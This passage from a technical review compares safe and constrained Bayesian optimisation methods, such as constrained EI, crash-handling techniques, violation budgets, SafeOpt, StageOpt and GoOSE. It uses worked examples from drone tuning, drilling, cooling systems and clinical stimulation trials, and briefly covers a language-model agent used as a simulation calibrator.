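| logGoldsteinPrice | 2 | 1.08 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
| Cosines | 2 | 0.48 | under 0.00001 | 0.41 | under 0.00001 |
| WangFreitas | 1 | 0.013 | 2.00 | 2.00 | under 0.00001 |

On the first three functions, greedy search did as well as EI. On Cosines, its median error was 0.41, compared with 0.000006 for EI, and it did barely better than tests spread evenly without any model. A search that gets stuck like this may be fairly safe, since it keeps testing around one place, but it wastes most of its tests.

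The WangFreitas function has a broad local peak and a narrower, higher peak surrounded by a flat region. EI also got stuck on this function, presumably because the model's uncertainty about the flat region had become low. Random tests found the narrow peak because their locations did not depend on that uncertainty.

Those random tests are also as dangerous as any others drawn from the whole region. A run of 250 flights includes about 25 of them. If one positive gain is enough to crash the drone, about 27% of the area its team searched would cause a crash, so those 25 flights would produce six or seven crashes. A run of 30 flights would include about three random ones and produce 0.8 crashes on average, not counting any caused by gains that are too low or by greedy choices.

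Greedy search catches up when there are more inputs. De Ath and colleagues found it competitive on most of their high-dimensional functions, where ε-greedy search beat the standard rules. In 10 dimensions, changing ε made little difference on the functions that the surrogate could model reasonably well. They also used a fluid simulation to optimise the shape of a pipe with 10 parameters. After 250 tests, EI, greedy search and both ε-greedy versions were statistically indistinguishable. In a simulated four-parameter task in which a robot pushes an object to a target, the greedy methods beat EI, PI and UCB.

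*Expected Improvement versus Predicted Value in Surrogate-Based Optimization* (Rehbach, Zaefferer and colleagues, 2020) reports similar results from a broader comparison of EI and greedy search, using 24 standard functions in 2, 3, 5 and 10 dimensions and 300 tests per run. In two dimensions, EI finished significantly ahead on 8 functions and greedy search on 3. In five dimensions, EI was ahead on 3 and greedy search on up to 7. In ten dimensions, greedy search was ahead on 9, and EI was never ahead for more than a short stretch of the run.

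Which method did better also depended on the number of tests. In two dimensions, greedy search was slightly ahead for about the first 60 tests, and EI overtook it at around 70. A hardware search with 30 tests would end well before that point. Even so, of the 24 software packages that the team checked, 15 used EI by default and three used the predicted value.

De Ath and colleagues attribute the high-dimensional results to an inaccurate surrogate model. With 250 tests in 10 dimensions, the model's predicted best point may be far from the true one and jumps as new data arrive, so greedy search ends up exploring even though it ignores uncertainty.

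Rehbach and colleagues measured the distance from each proposed test to the nearest earlier one. Where greedy search stagnated in two and three dimensions, it proposed points very close to earlier tests, while EI took much larger steps. In ten dimensions, the two rules took steps of similar size on a function with many local peaks. On a function with a sharp ridge, greedy search still stayed closer to earlier tests than EI did, but the gap was smaller. So greedy search has much less tendency to stay near earlier tests as the number of parameters grows, which is also when its results compare best with those of EI. Neither study counted unsafe evaluations.

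### Methods without a model

Random search ignores all earlier results, so its risk on every test stays at the unsafe share of the region. On the drone's grid this share is again about 27% if one positive gain causes a crash. Thirty random flights would then cause eight crashes on average, and the chance of no crash would be about 0.01%.

The other common model-free methods start from a tested point and move outward. The simplest random form of hill climbing adds a small random step to the best input so far and tests the result. If the result is better, it becomes the new starting point; otherwise, the search tries another random step from the same point. Mesh adaptive direct search uses a pattern of steps instead. The version that Audet and colleagues use tests points within a frame around the best input, along directions at right angles to each other and their opposites. Each round takes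 up to 4 tests with 2 parameters and up to 40 with 20.

Nelder–Mead, the best-known simplex method, moves a triangle when there are two parameters. Suppose the drone's triangle has corners at gains of (−0.40, −0.40), (−0.35, −0.40) and (−0.40, −0.35), and the first scores worst. The midpoint of the other two is (−0.375, −0.375). The method reflects the worst corner through this midpoint and tests (−0.35, −0.35). If that is the best result so far, the method also tests a point twice as far from the midpoint, (−0.325, −0.325), and keeps the better of the two. If the reflected point does badly, the method tries one closer to the midpoint, and if that also fails, it shrinks the whole triangle towards its best corner. A run of successes makes the triangle larger, so the method can be taking its longest steps when it reaches a safety limit.

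After a failed test, Nelder–Mead only pulls back, and it may soon propose another point beyond the same limit. Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, used the method to fit ten parameters of a simulation of anal cancer. Without a constraint, it needed 486 evaluations on average. They then required the parameters, one for each age group, never to increase with age, and gave any candidate that broke this rule an infinitely bad score. The average rose to 21,917 evaluations, and almost all the extra ones were spent on candidates that broke the rule. In a simulation this only wasted computation, but on a machine that is damaged when it exceeds a limit, the same behaviour would cause damage repeatedly.

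In each generation, CMA-ES draws a group of candidates from a normal distribution centred on its current best guess, tests them all and ranks the results. The new centre is a weighted average of the better half. It then stretches the distribution along directions that led to good candidates. It lengthens its steps if recent moves of the centre pointed the same way and shortens them if they cancelled out. The method adjusts only after testing the whole group, which by a common default is 6 candidates with 2 parameters and 12 with 20.

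CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the current candidates to generate the next ones. A candidate that destroys the drone ranks last, but so does one that merely flies worse than the rest of its group, so CMA-ES moves away from the first no faster than from the second.

### How far a small step reaches

These methods start from points that have already worked, so small steps can keep them from trying unsafe settings. How small the steps must be depends heavily on the number of parameters.

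Suppose that every input within a distance of 0.3 of the starting point is safe, and that a hill climber changes each coordinate by an independent Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. In two dimensions, the chance that the first step leaves the safe ball is

exp(−0.3² / (2 × 0.1²)) = exp(−4.5) = 1.1%

In d dimensions, the squared length of the step divided by 0.1² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The step leaves the ball when this quantity exceeds 9.

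| Dimensions | Typical step length | Steps that leave the safe ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 98% |

The change in each coordinate is as small in 20 dimensions as in two, but the typical length of the whole step grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. An engineer who tunes 20 settings and considers a change of 0.1 in each to be cautious would leave the known-safe region on almost every test. Reducing the standard deviation to just under 0.05 would bring the share of tests outside the region back to about 1%, but would slow progress.

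A step outside the ball reaches an input that may be safe but is not known to be. In a region with few unsafe inputs, every such step might turn out to be safe.

The figures also apply only to the first step. The safe ball stays fixed while the search moves. In two dimensions, after nine accepted steps in random directions, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.3 around its starting value, and the search has a 61% chance of being outside the ball. A hill climber may leave the ball sooner, because it keeps only the steps that improve the score, and these tend to point in the same direction.

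A real search rarely has a known radius like 0.3. Users choose the step size to make good progress, and the basic algorithms don't compare it with the distance to the nearest hazard. Some local methods calculate a safe radius from a limit on how fast g can change, but an ordinary hill climber doesn't, so one that has caused no damage so far may not have reached the edge of the safe region yet.

### A language-model agent as the optimiser

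Gómez-Guillén and colleagues also replaced the optimiser with a language model. Their agent read a description of the cancer simulation, the meaning of each parameter and all earlier results, then proposed the next set of values with a short written reason. It did not calculate σ. Without the constraint, it reached a median error about 27 times lower than a BO method designed for many parameters, and it used 16 evaluations while the BO method used 110. With the constraint, the two methods reached similar errors.

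The agent was instructed to make large moves early, and in one published log it began by lowering all ten parameters from 0.4 to 0.25 at once, a distance of 0.47. That changed an underestimate of about 23% into overestimates of 10% to 20%, and the next proposal removed most of the error. The agent could take such a long step because it could predict which way each parameter would move the result.

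The study offers no evidence on whether such an agent is safer than BO. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues do not report how many proposals by either method broke the constraint. They knew the constraint as a formula, so their software could reject any proposal that broke it before the simulation ran. That check would not be possible for a safety limit that can only be discovered by testing.

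## Constrained Bayesian optimisation: learning the limit while allowing violations

Constrained BO fits one surrogate model to the objective f and another to the safety quantity g. Each test measures both, so the search learns where the safety limit lies while it looks for the best input. It usually uses the model of g to reduce a candidate's acquisition value according to the candidate's chance of breaking the constraint.

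### Expected improvement with a discount for risk

Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, make two changes to EI. An input that breaks the constraint counts as no improvement, however good its score, and f* becomes the best value among the tested inputs that met the constraint. Let Δ(x) equal 1 if g(x) ≥ h and 0 otherwise. The improvement is then Δ(x) max(0, f(x) − f*). If the models of f and g are independent, its average is a product:

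EI_c(x) = P(g(x) ≥ h) × EI(x)

The first factor is the probability of feasibility, which is the probability that the input meets the constraint. If there are several independent constraints, the probabilities of meeting each one are multiplied, so an input with a 90% chance of meeting each of five constraints keeps only 59% of its EI.

The product can overestimate the true average where performance and danger rise together. If a drill setting is likely to be very fast only when it is also unsafe, most of the large improvements fall in cases where Δ is zero.

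*Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) traces this rule to work by Schonlau and colleagues in 1998, which several groups later repeated independently. The rule is still commonly used. *Efficient Multi-Objective Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Bridge Girder* (2025) calls it a popular choice, and Stenger and colleagues cite hardware studies that applied it to a computer-controlled machine tool and a four-legged robot.

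The formula needs at least one feasible input, because otherwise f* does not exist. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, therefore ignore f at first and test wherever the probability of feasibility is highest. Suppose the only test so far returned g = −1, the threshold is −0.5 and the model is the one-point example from earlier. The chance of meeting the constraint is 21% at a distance of 0.5 from the failed test and 69% at a distance of 3, so the next test is far away. *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) criticises this stage as inefficient because it does not use the data on f, although it does choose the input least likely to fail under the model.

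### Why the discount does not limit the risk

The table applies constrained EI to the three candidates from the earlier example.

| Candidate | EI | Probability of feasibility | Constrained EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.040 | about 100% | 0.040 |
| B | 0.079 | 99.94% | 0.079 |
| C | 0.083 | 69% | 0.058 |

Ordinary EI chose C, but with the discount the choice is B. Suppose B then returns 0.8, as predicted, and nothing else changes. B now has almost no chance of beating the best value of 1.0, so its score drops to about zero. That leaves C with the highest score, 0.058 against 0.040 for A, so the search tests C and takes the 31% risk one step later than it would have without the discount.

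The search would have chosen A next only if C's chance of being unsafe had been above 52%. No level of risk rules out a candidate in advance. A candidate with ten times the EI of a perfectly safe rival would be chosen over it even with an 89% chance of failure. Safe candidates also tend to lose EI as the search learns about them, which makes risky ones relatively more attractive.

The choice of the next point also depends on the prior. With the more pessimistic prior mean of −1 for g, C would score only 0.026, so A would be next. To limit the risk, a rule has to reject every candidate whose probability of feasibility is below some minimum, whatever its EI. A minimum of 95% would exclude C under either prior.

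Other constrained rules choose tests for the information they provide. Predictive entropy search with constraints favours tests that should reveal the most about where the best feasible input lies, while constrained max-value entropy search favours those that should reveal the most about the best feasible value. *Joint Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Planning, Guidance, Control, and State Estimation* (2022) used max-value entropy search to tune a simulated underwater vehicle because it had outperformed constrained EI in earlier work. Stenger and colleagues add that, unlike constrained EI, it doesn't need a feasible starting point, and that it avoids constrained EI's difficulties with noise.

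These rules do not prevent violations either, as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause note in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. A test just beyond the limit can score well because it shows where the limit is.

### More violations than random search

In one task, Gardner and colleagues tuned two settings of a shortcut for finding similar items in a data set. They aimed to make the search as fast as possible without raising the classification error above that of an exact search, and they counted the tests that broke this limit. Constrained EI and random search each had 100 tests per run, and the table gives averages over ten runs.

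| Data set | Speed-up, constrained EI | Speed-up, random search | Tests that broke the constraint, constrained EI | Tests that broke the constraint, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Faces | 3.3 | 2.6 | 89% | 70% |
| COIL | 18.6 | 9.7 | 84% | 74% |
| Isolet | 7.0 | 5.5 | 67% | 48% |
| USPS | 3.6 | 3.3 | 81% | 69% |
| Letters | 1.6 | 1.6 | 70% | 93% |
| Adult | 2.8 | 2.5 | 97% | 96% |
| W8a | 3.0 | 2.3 | 54% | 54% |
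| MNIST | 1.7 | 1.4 | 71% | 64% |

Constrained EI had a higher average speed-up than random search on all eight data sets, though only slightly on Letters. It also broke the constraint more often on six of them, even though it modelled the constraint and random search did not.

Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the position of the best settings. Rougher shortcuts are faster but less accurate, so the fastest permitted settings lie right at the accuracy limit. Constrained EI concentrates its tests there, and many of them violate the limit.

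How often constrained Bayesian optimisation breaks the constraint, compared with random search, depends on the task. In a two-dimensional simulation with 30 tests, constrained expected improvement (EI) broke the constraint 14 times and random search 22 times. Most of the region was infeasible, and constrained EI soon narrowed its search to the area around the best feasible point and one attractive but infeasible point.

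### Crashes that return no measurement

Constrained EI assumes that a failed test still returns a value of g, but a crash may not return one. Discarding the test would leave both models unchanged, so the same input would still have the highest score and the search would crash the drone there again.

The simplest remedy is to record a fixed, very bad score for every crash. Gelbart and colleagues tried this with ordinary BO on two machine-learning tasks and found that it performed poorly, because a GP does not fit a sudden drop well. Stenger and Abel (2022), in *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems*, explain that the drop also affects predictions elsewhere, because fitting it requires a short length-scale over the whole region. This leaves more of the region uncertain, so a penalty meant to keep the search away from danger can make it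 explore more.

Their alternative replaces the fixed penalty with virtual data points, which they calculate as follows (for a score that the search maximises).

1. Fit a GP to the successful tests only.
2. Use it to predict the score at each crashed input.
3. Record the pessimistic value μ − 3σ there, as if the test had returned it.
4. If necessary, adjust this value so that it is no lower than the worst successful score and at least 3σ below the best one.

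If candidate B had crashed, its virtual score would be 0.8 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.4, provided some successful test had scored −0.4 or lower. That is low enough to discourage another test there, but close enough to the neighbouring scores for a smooth model to fit. The algorithm recalculates every virtual score after each new test.

Stenger and Abel tried the method on ten simulated control problems with two to five parameters. In seven of the problems, some settings caused crashes. These made up between 7% and 52% of the settings sampled along random lines through the optimum. They measured each search's shortfall from the best known result as a percentage of random search's median shortfall. With max-value entropy search, virtual data points reduced the median shortfall on six of the seven problems. It fell from 25% to 6% for a balancing robot with two parameters, but rose from 28% to 43% for an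 underwater vehicle, where crashes were most common.

Other methods did better than BO overall. Pattern search, a model-free method that takes steps around the best input so far, did best on the two-parameter problems, and a hybrid of pattern search and BO did best on those with three to five parameters. Stenger and Abel suggest that the hybrid benefits from having another strategy when crashes have spoiled the GP. They did not report how many crashes each method caused.

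Virtual data points change only the data, so they work with other kinds of BO. For example, *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (2024) combines them with a local search.

Another approach is to train a classifier on the successes and failures, and multiply EI by its predicted chance of success. A classifier trained only on these labels cannot distinguish a success with a wide margin from a near failure. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) keeps that information by using a GP that accepts both kinds of result. The GP uses the measured value of g from each successful test, but for a failed test it uses only the fact that g was on the wrong side of the threshold. The threshold is also estimated from the data. With this method, a four-legged robot learned to jump significantly higher than it had with manual tuning.

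Crashes need different treatment when a person judges the results by comparing two settings at a time. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) records each crashed setting as losing to every setting that did not crash. Five crashes and twenty successes therefore provide 100 comparisons without further tests or questions.

### When a violation is worth its cost

Gelbart and colleagues tuned a neural network whose training sometimes broke down, but each breakdown wasted only computing time. They treat chemical experiments that might explode as a different case, because nobody wants to find the limit through "trial and error explosions of our laboratory". If chemists already know which combinations explode, they can give the search a formula that excludes those combinations before any test.

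Failed tests can be very informative if feasible inputs are rare. In a second simulation by Gardner and colleagues, the feasible regions were so small that none of 30 random tests landed in one. Constrained EI used its failed tests to learn the shape of g and quickly found the feasible regions.

A simple example shows how much allowing a few failures can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a drill bit breaks above some speed between 0 and 1, each test shows only whether the bit broke, and an engineer wants to locate that speed to within 1/128 of the range.

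| Broken bits allowed | Tests needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 127 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 |

If the engineer can break only one bit, the speed has to go up in steps of 1/128 until the bit breaks. With seven bits, the engineer can test the middle of the remaining range each time. Being allowed to break a second bit saves 111 tests, while the last four bits together save only two.

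If no bit may break, these tests cannot show that any speed above the fastest one tested is safe. With a continuous measurement, such as the strain on the bit, a model could predict the limit from tests at safe speeds. SafeOpt and other safe BO methods depend on measurements of this kind.

### A budget for the number of failures

The excursion-search method of Marco and colleagues allows at most B failures in T tests and adjusts its required probability of feasibility, ρ, as it uses up this budget. When ρ is above 50%, the search considers only inputs whose probability of meeting the constraint is at least ρ. When ρ is 50% or lower, or if the search has not yet found a safe area, it sets no minimum and instead multiplies its acquisition function by the probability of feasibility, as constrained EI does.

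After each test, the method updates z = Φ⁻¹(ρ) by adding

(z_safe − z) F/b + (z_risk − z) b/(2n)

where F is 1 if the test failed and 0 otherwise, b is the number of failures left and n is the number of tests left. The values z_safe and z_risk correspond to ρ = 99% and ρ = 1%. The first term makes the search more cautious after a failure, especially if few failures are left. The second gradually makes it bolder, especially if it has many failures left and few tests in which to use them.

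Suppose ρ starts at 10%, with a budget of ten failures in 100 tests. A failure on the first test raises ρ only to 18%, so the search can still test risky points. If ρ is at 10% when a failure leaves only one more in the budget and 50 tests remain, ρ jumps to 99%. It stays at 99% once the budget is used up, so further failures are unlikely but still possible.

Marco and colleagues compared the method with constrained EI and predictive entropy search, again with ten failures allowed in 100 tests. They stopped the other two methods once the budget ran out. On a function with six parameters, their method averaged 90 safe tests, compared with 68 for constrained EI and 61 for predictive entropy search. Its average shortfall from the optimum was 0.09, compared with 0.33 and 0.14, although results for all three varied widely between runs. On a function with ten parameters, it made 28 safe tests,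 compared with 15 and 16, but no method came close to the optimum.

### A budget for the size of violations

Counting failures treats a slight overshoot and a severe one as equal. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each violation a weight that rises with its size and sets a budget for the total. In the paper's main example, the weight is the square of the overshoot, so a budget of 10 covers ten overshoots of 1 degree or one of about 3.2 degrees.

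Violation-aware BO chooses the input with the highest constrained EI among those unlikely to exceed the remaining budget, or a set fraction of it. Suppose the search may use the whole remaining budget on one test and requires a 99% chance of staying within it. With 4 units left, the budget allows g to fall 2 below the threshold of −0.5. Under the model, g at candidate C has a 99.4% chance of being above −2.5, so the search may test C despite the 31% chance of a violation. With 1 unit left, the budget allows g to fall only 1 below the threshold. The chance of staying within that limit is 93%, so the search cannot test C.

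If the model's probabilities are correct, the chance of staying within budget throughout the search is at least the product of the chances required at each step. For a 90% chance of this over 20 tests, each test needs a chance of about 99.5%.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a detailed simulation of a cooling system. They tuned the position of a valve and the speeds of two fans to reduce power consumption, while trying to keep the refrigerant leaving the compressor below 331 kelvin. Brief, small overshoots do little harm, but large ones can damage the compressor.

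In 20 steps with a budget of 10, the method cut power consumption by about 9% from the best initial safe setting. It stayed within budget and improved slightly faster than ordinary constrained BO. A larger budget brought little further benefit. Ordinary constrained BO exceeded the budget of 10 more than tenfold, mostly in the last few steps, when it made large changes to the valve while the indoor fan was running slowly. A single overshoot of just over 10 kelvin would be enough to exceed the budget by that much.

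## Safe Bayesian optimisation: testing only what the model can certify

Safe BO does not budget for violations. It rejects every input that the surrogate model cannot certify as safe, and searches among the rest. The certificate uses the same ingredients as UCB, with the sign of the uncertainty reversed. UCB ranks inputs by μ(x) + βσ(x), using the model of f. Certification uses the model of g to ask how bad an input could plausibly be, and requires

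μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

The table applies both formulas to the three candidates from the earlier example, with β = 2 and h = −0.5.

| Candidate | UCB score | Lower bound on g | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| B | 1.6 | 0.0 | yes |
| C | 2.0 | −2.0 | no |

C has the highest UCB score, but the rule rejects it, so UCB picks B from the other two. Constrained EI also chose B first, but it switched to C once B had no expected improvement left. Certification excludes C as long as its lower bound is below the threshold, however much the search might gain from testing it.

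The rule amounts to a minimum probability of feasibility. With β = 2, an input needs at least a 97.7% chance of being safe under the model, so the rule rejects C, which has a 69% chance. A larger β makes UCB explore more but makes certification stricter. With β above 3.25, the rule would reject B as well.

Before the first test, every input in this example has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each input's lower bound is −2, so the model cannot certify any input as safe. The search therefore needs a safe seed, which Stenger and colleagues call a key assumption of safe BO.

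### How SafeOpt chooses a test

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which much of the later work builds. In the original version, f is both the quantity to maximise and the safety quantity, so the search must never test an input where f is below h. For example, f could be the effect of a therapy and h the minimum effect allowed. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig later extended the algorithm, as SafeOpt-MC, to safety quantities separate from f.

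SafeOpt works on a finite grid of inputs and repeats five steps.

1. Compute the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ at each input, and keep only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals for that input. The lower bound l(x) can then only rise, and the upper bound u(x) can only fall.
2. Enlarge the safe set. An input x′ joins the set if some input x already in it satisfies l(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them and L is the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast f can change per unit of distance.
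3. List the possible maximisers. These are the safe inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. No other safe input can be the best.
4. List the expanders. These are the safe inputs that would certify at least one new input if their true value were as high as their upper bound.
5. Test the possible maximiser or expander with the widest interval, then refit the model.

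The search can stop when the widest interval on the two lists is narrower than a chosen tolerance ε. It then returns the safe input with the highest lower bound.

Suppose A and B are the only inputs in the safe set. A has the highest lower bound, 0.8, and both upper bounds exceed it, so both inputs are possible maximisers. SafeOpt tests B because its interval is wider, at 1.6 compared with 0.4 for A.

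Step 5 favours uncertain inputs even more directly than UCB does, because the predicted mean affects only which inputs are on the lists. SafeOpt therefore explores heavily, but only among certified inputs. It never removes an input from the safe set, so an input certified by mistake early in the search stays in the set.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) keeps this structure of a safe set, possible maximisers and expanders, but computes the bounds differently.

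### How far one safe test reaches

Step 2 certifies every input within a distance of (l(x) − h)/L of a safe input x. A's lower bound of 0.8 is 1.3 above the threshold, so the certified radius around A is 0.65 if L = 2, but only 0.13 if L = 10. In six dimensions, the larger L reduces the certified volume around A by a factor of more than 15,000.

Suppose a drill's safety quantity is 0.8 at the seed speed and falls by 1 for each unit of extra speed, and that measurements have no noise. The bit then breaks at speeds more than 1.3 units above the seed. With L = 2, the test at the seed certifies the next 0.65 units. A test at the edge of that range returns 0.15 and certifies another 0.325. Each test halves the remaining distance, so seven tests cover 99% of the way to the limit. With L = 10, each test covers only a tenth of the remaining distance, and the same progress takes 44 tests.

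No bit breaks in either case, because each measurement shows how much margin is left. The steps also get shorter near the limit, while Nelder–Mead's don't necessarily. But this safety depends on L being large enough. With L = 0.5, the method would certify speeds up to 2.6 units above the seed after the first test, twice the distance at which the bit breaks.

### The guarantee and its conditions

SafeOpt's theorem makes four assumptions:

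- f never changes faster than L allows.
- f is not too rough for the kernel. Its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a measure of roughness, must stay below a known bound.
- The noise averages zero and stays within a known limit.
- Every seed is truly safe.

It also requires a β that grows during the search, although experiments often fix the multiplier at 2 or 3. If all this holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every test in the SafeOpt run is safe and, after a certain number of tests t*, the recommended input is within ε of the reachable optimum.

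The reachable optimum is the best input that a sequence of certifiable steps can reach from the seeds. Sui and colleagues define one such step by

R(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

and repeat it until the set stops growing. This uses the true values of f, less the tolerance ε, because noisy tests never reveal a value exactly. In the drill example with ε = 0.1, the reachable speeds end 1.2 units above the seed, just short of the limit at 1.3. No algorithm that learns f only to within ε can certify anything beyond the reachable set, so the theorem does not promise the global optimum.

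The proof relies on always testing the input with the widest interval. While the safe set stays the same, repeated tests narrow the intervals of the possible maximisers and expanders. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next test enlarges the safe set or the set already contains every reachable input. Once every possible maximiser's interval is that narrow, the search has found a nearly optimal input within the current safe set.

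t* grows at least in proportion to the number of reachable inputs, and at least quadruples when ε is halved. If even a thousand of the 10,000 gain pairs on the drone's grid were reachable, t* would be far above the 30 flights in that study. For such a short search, the theorem guarantees safety but gives no useful bound on the quality of the result.

### SafeOpt against ordinary UCB

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with ordinary UCB and with Safe-UCB, which picks the certified input with the highest UCB score. They first ran the methods on 100 random functions drawn from a GP on a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 safe seeds for each function and 100 tests per run. The model had the correct kernel, and they estimated L from the slopes of functions drawn from the same GP, so the conditions closely matched the theory's assumptions.

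SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were very unlikely to test an input whose value fell below the safety threshold, while ordinary UCB made some unsafe evaluations. On average, ordinary UCB also found better inputs than the best one the safe methods could reach, because it could cross unsafe regions.

SafeOpt got closer to the reachable optimum than Safe-UCB did. Inputs at the edge of the safe set often have values just above the safety threshold. UCB gives such poor inputs low priority, so Safe-UCB sometimes stopped expanding the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum. SafeOpt tests them because the results can let the model certify new inputs as safe. In safe BO, exploration is therefore also how the search reaches better inputs.

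The second comparison used film ratings from 1 to 5. The algorithms recommended films that a user had already rated, and a recommendation was unsafe if the user's rating was below the average of all ratings. Ordinary UCB made its first unsafe recommendation considerably sooner than the two safe methods. For one user, all three started from *Return of the Jedi*. Ordinary UCB's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold, while the first four suggestions from each safe method stayed above it. Across 300 recommendations per user, the safe methods very rarely made unsafe ones.

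The third experiment used data from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in rats with spinal injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. The aim was to maximise muscle activity without choosing a configuration that produced too little. Ordinary UCB again broke the constraint quickly, while the two safe methods explored a large part of the reachable set. The safe methods also achieved clearly higher average muscle activity, because ordinary UCB tested some poor configurations.

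### Certifying from the model alone

Engineers rarely know L, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used a modified SafeOpt for their drone flights. It certifies an input when the input's own lower bound, μ − βσ, is at or above the threshold, which is the rule in the table at the start of this section.

The one-point model from earlier shows how this safe set grows. Suppose the noise-free measurement of 1.0 is now a measurement of g, with h = −0.5 and β = 2. The model certifies inputs up to a distance of 0.72. If the next test, at a distance of 0.5, returns exactly the predicted value of 0.88, the certified range on that side extends to about 1.24. This extension comes entirely from lower uncertainty, because the predicted mean stays the same everywhere.

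To find expanders, the modified algorithm optimistically assumes that a test at a safe input would return the upper bound there, refits the model with that value and checks whether any new input can be certified as safe. In the example, the upper bound at a distance of 0.5 is 1.82. Adding this value to the data would extend the certified range to about 1.87, so the input is an expander.

After L is dropped, the kernel still contains an assumption about how fast g can change. If the engineer had chosen a length-scale twice as long, the first measurement would have certified inputs up to a distance of 1.44 instead of 0.72.

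It also weakens the theory. Sui and colleagues can still prove a version of their theorem if an input may qualify either through L or through its own lower bound, but t* then depends on the size of the whole grid, not just the reachable part.

### Expanding first, then optimising

SafeOpt decides whether to expand the safe set or improve the result by comparing the widths of intervals. This makes less sense when f and g measure different things, such as gripping force and temperature, because changing the units of one could change which test SafeOpt runs next.

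In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) separate expanding the safe set from optimising within it. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first tests only expanders, choosing the one whose safety quantity is most uncertain. Once the safe set stops growing, StageOpt uses UCB or another ordinary rule to choose points within it. In a medical trial, researchers could ask patients only about comfort in the first stage and assess the treatment's benefit in the second.

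In runs of 100 tests on random functions, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner. It spent up to 80 tests on expansion, but switched to optimisation earlier if the set had not grown for ten tests.

The same study also ran constrained EI with each test limited to a 0.1% risk, to keep the total risk over 100 tests at 10%. Constrained EI then failed to find the optimum, while SafeOpt and StageOpt did well. Requiring a minimum probability of feasibility makes constrained EI more cautious, but it does not make the method test inputs to learn whether others are safe.

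The team then used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns meant to improve a tetraplegic patient's grip. In 564 trials over ten weeks, the algorithm chose no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen. This is a rare test on a person, but it involved a single patient, and many experiments could not run the hundreds of trials that the method needed to outperform the experts.

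### Expanding only where it is useful

SafeOpt and StageOpt try to learn the whole boundary of the safe set, even where f is too low for the boundary to matter. Turchetta and colleagues' method, GoOSE, expands the set only when another algorithm selects a test point outside it.

The other algorithm can be ordinary UCB. If UCB suggests a certified input, GoOSE tests it. If the input is not yet certified, GoOSE tests certified inputs that could help certify it. GoOSE continues until it certifies the input or finds that the input could not be certified even if g were as high as its upper bounds allow. In the second case, GoOSE discards the input and UCB suggests another.

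GoOSE keeps a second, optimistic safe set of inputs that might still become safe. It computes this set from the upper bounds on g instead of the lower ones. UCB may choose only from this larger set, so the search can target an uncertain input like C without testing it.

Turchetta and colleagues compared the methods on random functions in one and two dimensions. GoOSE had a smaller average shortfall from the best safely reachable value than SafeOpt or StageOpt, especially in two dimensions, where the safe set has a longer boundary. These experiments used the same function for performance (f) and safety (g), which favours GoOSE because performance is then always poor at the safety limit. In the task from Gardner and colleagues, the fastest permitted settings were at the limit, so tests near the boundary would waste less. In the worst case, GoOSE may still have to explore everything that is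 safely reachable.

### The cost of expansion to those taking part

When each test is a patient's treatment, how good every test is matters as well as the final recommendation. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) therefore studies cumulative regret, the total shortfall of the tests relative to the best safe input. Safe methods usually lack UCB's guarantee that the average shortfall tends to zero, because expanding the safe set may require many tests at poor inputs.

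Losalka and Scarlett recover the guarantee when the danger always increases with one variable, as toxicity often does with a drug's dose. Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, assumes that a dose of zero is safe whatever the other settings are. For any choice of those settings, the safe doses are therefore all those from zero up to some limit.

M-SafeOpt also uses a lower limit on how fast toxicity rises with the dose and an upper limit on how fast the benefit can rise. From these it calculates the highest dose that could still be safe and the greatest benefit possible at that dose. If that benefit could not beat the best treatment found so far, it stops raising the dose for those settings.

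In a simulated trial of two drugs, toxicity rose with both doses but effectiveness peaked at intermediate ones. M-SafeOpt chose no unsafe doses, and its average shortfall kept falling. SafeOpt-MC continued to test doses near the safety limit even where they were less effective. It still identified good doses, but its simulated patients received worse treatment during the search.

### Searching without a grid

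SafeOpt has to check every input on its grid and work out whether each safe input could certify any of the others. A grid with 50 settings per parameter has 2,500 points in two dimensions but more than 15 billion in six. SafeOpt-like methods are already difficult to apply above three dimensions, according to Bottero, Luis and colleagues in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*.

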